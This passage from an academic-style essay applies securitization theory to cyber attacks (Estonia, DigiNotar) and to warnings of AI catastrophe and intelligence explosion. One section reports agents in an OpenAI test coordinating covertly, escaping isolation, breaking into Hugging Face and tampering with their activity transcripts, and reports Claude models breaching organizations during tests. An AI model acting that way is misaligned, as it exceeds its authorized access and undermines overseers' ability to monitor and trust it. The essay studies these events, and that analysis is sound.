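Estonian officials did not persuade their allies to treat the attacks as grounds for invoking Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause. The defence minister complained that NATO did not define cyberattacks as a clear military action. One obstacle was that nobody could prove who was responsible. Estonian officials said they had traced the first round to internet addresses in President Putin's administration, and the foreign minister openly accused Russia. Russian officials replied that hackers could have misused those addresses. In the second round, the attackers used networks of hijacked computers, which made them even harder to trace. NATO and the European Union distanced themselves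 from the accusation against Russia. In January 2008, an Estonian court fined a student from the Russian-speaking minority for attacking the website of the prime minister's party.

The other obstacle was the modest damage. The attackers did not break into the systems that control electricity, finance or traffic, and an hour without online banking was hard to describe as war. The *Daily Mail* remarked that "in Estonia no one died", which was true of the website attacks, although at least one person died during the demonstrations.

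The Estonian government needed someone with technical authority to confirm its most important claim, that Russia had ordered the attacks, but the available evidence didn't allow it. James Andrew Lewis, a technology specialist at a Washington research institute, ridiculed the idea that the attacks had brought Estonia to its knees. An audience that trusts experts can therefore become harder to convince when the experts disagree with officials.

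The case illustrates the framework but is a weak test of it, because Hansen and Nissenbaum explain the success and the failure after the fact. A simpler explanation is that NATO governments had reason to help a member under attack, and good reason not to risk a war with Russia over websites. A better test would compare the attack on Estonia with a similar one on a country whose allies had not spent years hearing about cyber disasters.

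### How an incident and a scenario strengthen each other

Hansen and Nissenbaum attribute part of Estonia's success to earlier warnings. By 2007, American officials and experts had been describing electronic disasters for about 15 years. The attacks resembled these scenarios closely enough for people to see them as a small version of the predicted disasters, which gave a few unreachable websites an importance they would not otherwise have had. Anyone who wanted to warn of a larger disaster could in turn cite Estonia.

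The danger is that people use the scenario to interpret the incident, and then use the incident as evidence for the scenario. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that hackers could shut down a whole country's infrastructure. A new incident should raise her estimate only if it is more likely to happen in a world where hackers have that ability than in one where they don't. Hackers can flood websites in both worlds, so an attack of that kind should leave her estimate close to 10 percent.

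But if she sees the flooded websites as the start of a cascade, she may treat them as four times as likely in the first world. Her odds then rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A second incident of the same kind raises them to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. She now thinks the first world is the more likely one, though she has learned nothing about power stations or how they are connected.

She would be right to change her mind about some other things. The Estonian attacks showed that people with a political grievance were willing to attack many of a country's institutions at once, and that they were hard to identify. The attacks provided much less evidence about whether such people could cause a blackout.

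The word "terrorism" likewise made the attacks seem graver, and the attacks in turn made terrorists seem more capable. Commentators warned that a group like al-Qaeda might copy the attacks, although nothing suggested that any such group had been involved. Existing American worries about China's cyber capabilities also made it easier to believe that the Kremlin was behind the attacks.

The cyber attacks on Estonia have been remembered for longer than Hansen and Nissenbaum thought sceptics might expect. The Kosovo war and the Zapatista uprising in Mexico had also been called the first cyber war, and people had largely forgotten that. Olteanu (2024), in *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*, writes that the attacks on Estonia completely shut down the entire government's infrastructure, which goes far beyond the websites that Hansen and Nissenbaum list.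 Retelling a modest incident in this way can make it the founding incident that cyber security had lacked.

### The three forms in Dutch and Swiss politics

In his Leiden University master's thesis, *Cyber Securitization and Security Policy*, Geelen (2016) argues that a single incident is too little evidence for the framework, so he examined several decades of Dutch policy papers and parliamentary debates. In the mid-1980s, Dutch policymakers treated computer security mainly as a matter of criminal law and technology. Around 2000 they made it part of protecting critical infrastructure, and later an issue of national security. Geelen concludes that Dutch policy came to fit the framework gradually. This is mildly reassuring, because finding the three forms would mean little if they appeared in every text about computers.

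All three concepts were prominent after the DigiNotar crisis of 2011. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. The Dutch government relied on them for its own sites. A hacker broke into the company and issued false certificates, which someone then used to spy on internet users in Iran.

The Socialist Party had earlier questioned plans to spend €90 million on military cyber security and to create a national cyber security centre. After the break-in, the party spoke of a "digital doomsday scenario" and called for a "digital fire brigade" of experts. The country's most widely read newspaper called the incident an act of cyber warfare.

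In 2012, government agencies and companies launched an awareness campaign warning citizens that "one click of the mouse can accidentally infect an entire network". The national strategy of 2014 expected the "competent citizen" to install updates and choose good passwords. Alarm about the DigiNotar hack thus supported demands on citizens, although the hacker had got in through the company's own poor security and no citizen's password could have stopped him.

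The government had hired a security company, Fox-IT, to investigate. When Fox-IT reported that the hacker had compromised all of DigiNotar's servers, the government withdrew its trust in all the company's certificates. A newspaper called Fox-IT's founder, Ronald Prins, "the most powerful nerd in the Netherlands". He became a regular commentator and often argued for more cyber security. A journalist later described these arguments as threat inflation. His company went on to develop encryption for the armed forces.

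Prins had a commercial interest in more security, but his company's finding was more accurate than the government's initial belief that the hacker had reached only parts of DigiNotar. The alarm also had some basis, because the failure of one small company had made websites across the government untrustworthy. This was a real interlocking effect, though much smaller than those in the doomsday scenarios.

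Geelen's evidence is limited because he looked for three forms he already had in mind, and no second reader checked his classification of the texts. Several measures that followed the DigiNotar break-in, including the national centre, were already under way before it. As in Estonia, the incident probably sped up policies more than it created them.

Dunn Cavelty and Egloff (2021), in *Hyper‐Securitization, Everyday Security Practice and Technification*, examined how Swiss actors divided up roles and responsibilities over the years. They found all three forms in the political process, but technification was dominant. They consider this dominance a big challenge for democratic politics because people with less technical expertise find it very hard to contest decisions.

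If they are right, technification can dominate a country's cyber policy without an equally strong disaster scenario behind it. It also doesn't end every dispute, because agencies can argue for years over who is in charge without asking the public what the aims should be. Switzerland's National Centre for Cybersecurity began work in July 2020. In *Switzerland's new cybersecurity centre is a step in the right direction*, the same two authors noted that many political issues remained open and asked whether the bureaucratic wrangling over responsibilities would now end.

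### Whether cyber security is a sector of its own

Hansen and Nissenbaum concluded that cyber security deserved to be its own sector alongside the Copenhagen School's established ones. Olteanu disagrees. He accepts that governments have securitized cyber security, but points out that they have also securitized terrorism, organized crime and illegal migration, and nobody proposes a separate sector for each. New agencies and strategies therefore prove that an issue matters, but they are not enough to show that it forms a sector.

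Olteanu argues that a sector needs its own referent objects and its own actors, and that cyber security has neither. Online banking belongs to economic security, and classified networks belong to military and political security. He argues that data can't be the missing referent object because any particular data are tied to one of the existing sectors. The people who speak for cyber security are mostly the same governments, banks and parties that speak about other threats. Hacking can also fall under environmental security, as it did in 2010 when activists who opposed carbon trading took over the website of the European Climate Exchange and announced "climate on sale".

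Most of this fits Hansen and Nissenbaum's own view that a network matters politically because of its links to other referent objects. They reach a different conclusion because they define a sector largely by its "grammar", or way of arguing.

Olteanu's test may be too strict, since the established sectors also share referent objects. The Copenhagen School lists individuals, classes and states among the referent objects of the economic sector, and the state is also central to the military and political sectors. The other test, that interplay among the three forms makes a sector, may be too loose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments warned of collapsing hospitals, told citizens that anyone might be infecting others, and presented their measures as following the science. These messages combined all three forms, with many of the same links between them as in cyber security, so by this test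 pandemics could count as a sector too.

Olteanu quotes a 2018 interview in which Barry Buzan said there was "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors". He said the original list came from empirical research at the end of the twentieth century, and he acknowledged the debate over whether cyberspace is a separate sector or a component of the others. If sectors are only lenses for the analyst, as the school maintains, there may be no fact to settle the debate. An analyst can identify a cascading scenario in a minister's speech whether or not she treats cyberspace as a separate sector.

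### Burton and Lain's case for desecuritization

Burton and Lain think governments should stop treating cyber security as an emergency, whatever sector it belongs to. They argue that early alarms gave military and intelligence agencies a leading role that was later hard to take away. In 1999, for example, hackers who opposed NATO's bombing of Serbia blocked the alliance's public affairs website for several days. The hackers caused no major damage, and Burton and Lain suspect the military build-up that followed was out of proportion.

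Burton and Lain give the Millennium Bug as another example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations, and little went wrong. They conclude that people tend to overestimate the risks of new technologies. But the repairs may have prevented the failures. Sceptics reply that Italy and other countries that prepared less also had few problems, though these countries benefited from software that companies had repaired for customers everywhere.

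Burton and Lain also argue that the attacks on Estonia came from a conflict between groups with different identities, and that Estonian leaders obscured this by describing a national "blockade". A government that accepted their reading would have to address the position of its Russian-speaking minority as well as the security of its servers.

They suggest three ways to desecuritize cyber security, based on the Copenhagen School's work:

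- *Change the language.* It is too late to avoid talk of security altogether, but governments can describe the damage that attacks have done rather than the damage they might do.
- *Avoid security dilemmas.* In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look like preparations for an attack, so others arm themselves too. A government can reduce the danger by reporting software flaws instead of keeping them for its own use.
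- *Return the issue to normal politics.* Governments can accept that some attacks will succeed and plan for recovery, for instance by keeping paper ballots in case voting machines fail.

The first recommendation is risky when a danger has no precedent. Burton and Lain point out that by late 2020 COVID-19 had killed over a million people, while cyberattacks appeared to have killed one, a patient in Germany. Prosecutors later concluded that the attack had not caused her death. The comparison is a fair objection to calling cyberattacks the greater danger in 2020, but the number of people a danger has killed so far is a poor guide to how many it will kill. In 2019 someone could have dismissed warnings of a coronavirus pandemic because the SARS outbreak of 2003 had killed fewer than 800 people.

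It is also unclear who would carry out the plan. Military agencies gain influence from cyber threats and companies sell products to counter them, so Burton and Lain doubt that those who raised the alarm should be in charge of reducing it. They want the police, technology companies and civil society to do more, but concede that society may not be coordinated enough and that companies are reluctant to accept costs and liability.

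Moving work away from the military doesn't necessarily give the public more say. Burton and Lain observe that an independent malware analyst, not a security agency, found the kill switch that stopped the WannaCry attack. But he was a technical expert, and a system that relied on more people like him could remain just as technified. Asking society to become more resilient could also give ordinary users more duties.

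According to Olteanu's summary, Thumfart sees no need to choose between securitization and desecuritization, because governments and companies have to keep information and internet services available either way. Much of the repair work does have to be done either way, but the choice still affects how much of it is secret and who can object to it.

### Authoritarian states, silence and other technologies

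Hansen and Nissenbaum accept that their American material and their choice of Estonia may give the framework a Western, liberal bias. They expect disaster scenarios, everyday experience and technical authority to matter in authoritarian states too, but say the three may not be equally relevant everywhere. An authoritarian government that can simply block a website has less need to persuade users to cooperate. Estonian officials mostly addressed foreigners, but such a government mainly addresses its own people, so researchers studying it need to know the local language and politics well.

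When people are afraid to say what threatens them, Hansen and Nissenbaum propose reading their digital activities as a kind of text. For example, after the police arrest a blogger, many people might install software that hides their identity. This could be a sign of fear, but some of them may only want to watch foreign films. If nobody explains why they installed it, a researcher may attribute fears to people who don't have them.

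Hansen and Nissenbaum first call hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification "specific to the cyber sector", but they explain in their conclusion that all three also occur elsewhere and are only particularly striking in cyber security. The second statement fits their own examples better, since they find technification in missile defence and something like everyday security practices in environmental campaigns. If it is right, researchers can look for all three in other subjects. *Quantum technologies and geopolitics*, a comparison of parliamentary rhetoric, draws on their article and already extends securitization theory to quantum technologies.

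Finding one form in a new subject doesn't show that the other two are present, or that the three are linked. Quantum computers, for instance, could give experts great authority because so few people understand them. But hardly anyone has used one, so a speaker who warns that quantum computers will break the encryption of bank accounts has to appeal to listeners' experience of ordinary hackers.

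## Hypersecuritization in claims about AI catastrophe

Many warnings about artificial intelligence concern the death of everyone on Earth. They are macrosecuritizing in Buzan and Wæver's sense because their referent object is humanity. They are also hypersecuritizing if speakers describe many kinds of harm that set one another off almost at once, with no past incident to measure them by. Well-known warnings differ widely on these points.

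### Five warnings, mark by mark

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

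Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings they kill nearly everyone in 2030. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast" of about 50 pages that goes year by year and eventually month by month. A forecaster claims that events could well happen as described, whereas participants in RAND's 1996 exercise only had to suppose that the banks had failed.

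Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone in pursuit of aims nobody intended. They are confident about the outcome but not about how it would happen, just as someone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without predicting where each molecule will go.

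Two more warnings date from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up its own development so much that years of advances take months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

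| Warning | Many kinds of harm | Interlocking effects | Near-instant speed | No founding incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | No, only extinction | No | No | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Only in an illustrative story | Only in an illustrative story | Partly | Yes |
| Amodei | Yes | Weakly | Partly | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the explosion itself |

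The 2023 signatories warned of extinction, the most serious harm possible, but their sentence has only one of the four marks of hypersecuritization. They did not say how AI would cause extinction, how long it would take or what else would go wrong along the way. Their references to pandemics and nuclear war partly serve the purpose that Pearl Harbor served in cyber warnings, because readers already know what those disasters look like.

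Yudkowsky and Soares also concentrate on a single harm. In their book, they tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers and secretly spreads a disease that leaves people more dependent on AI. They present the story as one illustration among countless possible routes to catastrophe, so finding a flaw in it does not refute their argument. This also makes their argument harder to check than RAND's scenario.

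*AI 2027* is the closest of the five to RAND's scenario. In it, China steals an American model, which intensifies a race between the two countries. The race makes the leading company less cautious, and its managers keep using a system they have reason to distrust. Readers can dispute any of these links without rejecting the rest.

Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion in which better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. No system has to fail for this to continue, whereas in a cyber scenario one broken system breaks the next. The harms they fear, such as engineered viruses, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, mostly share this cause and needn't cause one another. They do describe two ways in which one problem could lead to another. If people take less part in AI research, they lose the expertise to notice problems, and a faulty system could then corrupt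 the design of its successors. And if one country seems about to gain a decisive lead, its rivals may attack before it gains one.

### How fast an intelligence explosion would be

Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's cyber disaster scenario takes fifteen minutes. None of the five AI warnings describes a catastrophe that fast from beginning to end. In *AI 2027* most victims die within hours, but only after about three years in which AI systems run more and more of the economy.

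Chan and colleagues explain their own estimate with a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, while better AI supplies more research labour. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour, and progress slows after AI has taken over all the research. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. An analysis of past progress in three areas of AI research put the central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if those values held and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

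Five weeks is slow compared with a blackout but fast compared with legislation. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a law that took as long would come into force after more than thirty years' worth of progress at today's rate. Hansen and Nissenbaum's mark of speed matters politically because it leaves no time to debate a response, and an intelligence explosion would come close to that.

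The estimate is fragile, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on limited data and a simplified model. If researchers need proportionally more computing power for experiments as AI models grow, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' skill. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis, adds that growth towards infinite speed within a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. But it also identifies a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and this might still be too fast for a parliament to cope with.

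Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the employees of leading AI companies. The employees may know more about what the newest systems can do, or they may have come to believe what their employers hope for.

Another difference is that people who warn of an AI catastrophe can treat speed as part of the problem to solve, because the pace of AI research depends on companies that governments can regulate. In his essay, Amodei proposes changing that pace. People who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor couldn't treat speed this way, because a government under cyberattack can't ask the attacker to slow down.

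### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes AI warnings by how quickly the predicted catastrophe would unfold. In the usual view, she says, an existential catastrophe is *decisive*, an abrupt and enormous event such as a superhuman AI seizing control. In her alternative it is *accumulative*, with smaller disruptions weakening society over years until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

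The harms she combines already exist in milder forms, and include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. A country where voters distrust every recording, many people have lost their jobs and hackers regularly disable hospitals might not survive a crisis it could have handled twenty years earlier.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario involves many interlocking kinds of harm. Its first phase is long and slow, but it ends in a fast cascade as a modest shock spreads from one weakened system to the next. This pattern resembles that of the environmental warnings Hansen and Nissenbaum compared with cyber warnings.

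In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe with no final crash. They argue that people have influence over governments and companies partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems become better and cheaper at these tasks, institutions have less reason to serve people. In their scenario, nobody seizes power at any particular moment, and no AI system has to rebel. Eventually, an efficient economy and a competent state operate with little regard for what people want, and people no longer have the means to change this.

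Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential catastrophe, so they share Yudkowsky and Soares's referent object. They also describe harms in the economy, culture and politics that reinforce one another. But no stage happens almost instantly, so their warning is macrosecuritizing rather than hypersecuritizing.

An account of a slow catastrophe, unlike one of a sudden catastrophe, has to explain why people would let it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes the gradual accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that every feedback in their scenarios makes the danger worse, whereas history suggests that people who are losing work and influence will organize, strike, vote and sometimes riot. He thinks the largest disruptions may come from what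 people do in anticipation of powerful AI, much as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail.

The objection works better against a prediction that the slide will go smoothly than against the claim that the slide is hard to stop. A company that refuses to replace its staff with cheaper AI may lose its customers to a competitor that does replace them. Protests succeed partly because the authorities need the protesters' labour, a need that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. The dispute is about whether opposition would come early enough, and an analyst can look for evidence in how workers and voters are already reacting.

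### Whether the July 2026 attack is a founding incident

When *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, nobody could point to a serious case of AI systems escaping control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of its AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, they instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity.

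OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on August 26. Forlini (2026) covered them and two outside reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and listed matters OpenAI had still not disclosed. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

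In a similar case, Anthropic admitted that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

A founding incident has to be an example of what a warning describes, though it need not be on the same scale, so whether the July attack qualifies depends on the warning. AI researchers had long warned that a system might pursue a goal by unauthorized means and evade the people supervising it. The July attack was a clear case of that, in the real world and at one of the leading companies. The attack would have been surprising if AI agents generally stayed within their instructions, so people who had thought they did should have changed their minds.

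It says far less about extinction. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with a similar degree of misalignment (the gap between what agents do and what their makers intend) could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

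This is how people use a founding incident, but the extrapolation is less well supported than it was for nuclear weapons. After 1945, physicists could calculate what a larger bomb would do to a city. Nobody can make a comparable calculation from one hacked company to the whole internet, let alone to mass death. Amodei also assumes that misalignment stays constant as capabilities grow. It could fall, since AI companies now have strong reasons to reduce it, or rise if more capable systems learn to hide it.

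How far one can extrapolate from the attack also depends on its cause. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on Amodei's essay, calls it irrelevant whether the recent hacks came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence. That may be true of their effect on public opinion, but the cause changes what they are evidence for. If the main fault was a badly isolated test environment, engineers can build a better one, and the attack implies little about future systems. If the agents would have looked for a way out of any environment, better isolation only works until they are clever enough to defeat it. Both faults were probably present, because agents with no tendency to exceed their instructions would have stayed in even a badly isolated environment.

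Speakers quickly presented the attack as part of a larger story. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. A warning shot by definition comes before a worse one, so anyone who accepts the phrase accepts part of the forecast. The 2007 attacks on Estonia similarly gained importance from earlier scenarios of cyber war. But the attackers in 2007 only did what hackers had done before, on a larger scale, while the agents in July did something that even a specialist in AI risk had not expected.

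The blogger TheZvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details emerged. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. In September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that most people could die. The July attack is already a founding incident for the narrower claim that companies can lose control of their agents, but for claims about extinction it is still a modest event whose force comes largely from the scenario.

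### Threat language in government documents

Politicians and officials may talk about AI quite differently from these authors. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official documents on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

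The researchers drew a network of terms for each jurisdiction, linking two terms if they appear within 15 words of each other more often than expected from their overall frequency. They then calculated how many links each term has and which terms are linked to other well-connected terms. They interpreted the first measure as a sign of what a government sees as the problem and the second as a sign of how it acts. Finally, they looked at which words are most closely associated with "safety".

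| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Term best linked to other central terms | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Closest companion of "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate, American officials as a system to be improved, and Chinese officials as part of the social order. An agreement on "AI safety" could therefore hide that they don't agree on what should be safe.

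The program kept some links involving important words such as "AI" and "safety" even when they failed the statistical test, which may have made those words look more central than they otherwise would. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American network partly describes a policy that no longer exists. Word patterns are also weak evidence of how a government acts.

Guo and Zhang begin from the view that governments have securitized AI. Their results give little support to this view if securitization is meant in the strict sense. Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control are not among the five highest-ranked terms on any measure in any of the three jurisdictions. The lists contain terms such as notified bodies, auditors, labels and filing requirements, which belong to the kind of regulation that applies to toys and medical devices. But Guo and Zhang studied laws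 and strategies, where officials rarely write as dramatically as Yudkowsky and Soares, and they did not examine catastrophe claims. Their documents also predate the July attack. Up to 2025, at least, these governments had not adopted a language of emergency in their main documents on AI, despite warnings of catastrophe.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that talk of extinction serves AI companies by drawing attention away from what they are already doing. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, follows Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, in calling such talk a diversion from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He lists three effects: governments misdirect money and attention, dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts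 present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or emphasized benefits. Participants who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried people considerably more than extinction did.

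This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger uses up the fear available for another. It doesn't test El Louadi's other two effects. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, even if the people involved can worry about everything at once. Reading a few headlines may also affect people differently from years of coverage. Researchers could test the claim about institutions by checking whether legislators who took up extinction dropped bills on surveillance or employment.

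The claim also depends on the two sets of concerns competing. On Kasirzadeh's account they don't, because surveillance, manipulation and unemployment bring about the catastrophe. A government that reduced these harms would therefore reduce accumulative risk, whatever it believed about superhuman AI.

### From "hypersecuritization" to "overblown"

AI warnings can have the marks of hypersecuritization without being overblown, although readers who know how Lacy and Prince or Thumfart use the term may infer otherwise. In the scenario these warnings describe, AI systems take over AI research, their abilities outrun everyone's ability to supervise them, and disasters in biology, computing and politics follow within months. If that happened, an accurate report written beforehand would have all four marks, because it would describe many kinds of harm that were connected, very fast and without precedent.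 A false report of the same events would have them too, so an analyst can't use the marks to tell which kind of report she is reading.

A claim can also avoid the hypersecuritization label and still be implausible or exaggerated. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario avoids it because the catastrophe is slow, but slowness doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. If Jedlička is right, their account is implausible for reasons unrelated to hypersecuritization. The 2023 statement has only one mark of hypersecuritization, but it could be as exaggerated as any scenario, since that depends only on how high the risk of extinction really is.

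A better version of the inference relies on track records. Predictions of collapse from bombing and from cyberattacks failed, which is a reason to ask for good evidence for AI warnings but a weak reason to dismiss them. The earlier forecasts failed largely because people repaired things and helped one another, and it is unclear whether that would protect them against systems that can outthink them. Nobody could record a correct prediction of extinction, so the track record of such warnings would consist entirely of failures even if the danger were high.

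Of the four marks, only the lack of a founding incident affects how much evidence there is for a claim. Other things being equal, a warning with precedents is better supported than one without. Amodei's essay is less hypersecuritizing than *AI 2027* because an attack had happened in the meantime. But a missing precedent only shows that a claim needs other evidence, such as experiments on AI systems or measurements of *r*.

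People also dismiss warnings because of how they sound. In an earlier essay from January 2026, Amodei distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he complained that much of it had used exaggerated language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. TheZvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* replies that words like "quasi-religious" lower a speaker's status without answering her argument. The reply is right about those words, but it does not address another part of Amodei's complaint, that the same people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. They could answer that part by providing evidence.

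### What critics and proponents can fairly claim

In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that sixty years of effort had produced no case of sustained self-improvement by a machine, and that humans had designed every important advance. He also pointed out that research spending had grown from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on a well-known test of general knowledge had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The second point is weak because models that already answer most of a test's questions correctly have few points left to gain.

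El Louadi's first point now holds only in part. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, but there is now some sign of AI systems doing AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that the share of its research work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This is a company's figure about its own product, and Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion.

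A more durable argument from critics is that a catastrophe requires several steps. Suppose there are five: AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates sharply, the resulting systems are misaligned, they escape control, and nobody manages to stop them. If each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17 percent, so someone who thinks every step is likely should still expect no catastrophe. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* can hide this, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable.

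Proponents can accept the arithmetic and still argue that a 17 percent chance of mass death would justify more precaution than societies take against almost anything else. They can add that the five steps lead to only one kind of disaster and leave out other routes, including Kasirzadeh's. They can also point out that critics who wait for an observed catastrophe are asking for evidence that would come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares make this central to their case, arguing that engineers learn from failed rockets and reactors, but none would be left to learn from a failure with superhuman AI.

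That reply is stronger against people who demand proof than against those who ask for better estimates. Without waiting for a disaster, researchers can investigate whether *r* exceeds 1, how much computing power experiments need, and whether companies can detect misalignment before they release a system. Companies hold much of the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to require them to report it, and a sceptic has as much reason to support that as Chan and colleagues do.

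### Whether a pause would be an extraordinary measure

A pause would be an extraordinary measure in the strict sense only if the authorities broke rules that normally bind them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and for a government moratorium if the companies wouldn't act. Neither a voluntary pause nor a moratorium passed by a legislature would break such rules, just as many countries' laws against human cloning don't. Such a moratorium would be drastic, but people could debate it beforehand, challenge it in court and repeal it later.

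Amodei wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now wants companies to slow down but not to halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. It would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves without people, and a controlled pace of progress. Amodei thus uses securitizing language to support an ordinary bill. An exception is most likely in competition law, since he acknowledges that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. Even there, a legislature could grant the exemption by its normal procedure.

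AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, goes further, listing measures that include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans for a loss of control. It urges governments to prepare these in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Speed, usually a reason to skip debate, is used here to argue for holding it early. A shutdown power could still become an extraordinary measure in practice, depending on who can invoke it, what evidence they need, and whether a court can review the decision.

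Yudkowsky and Soares do ask for extraordinary measures. They propose an international ban on owning more than a small number of advanced AI chips, perhaps eight, without monitoring. Countries would have to be ready to destroy a forbidden data centre by force, even in a state that had not agreed to the ban. Such an attack would break one of the basic rules of international law in the name of human survival.

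No government has accepted a measure like that, and the milder proposals have had a mixed reception. Alberto reports that the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments responded to a warning about humanity by warning that their own nation could fall behind the other. Amodei also appeals to this kind of danger, since one of his reasons against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

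## Everyday security practices and AI

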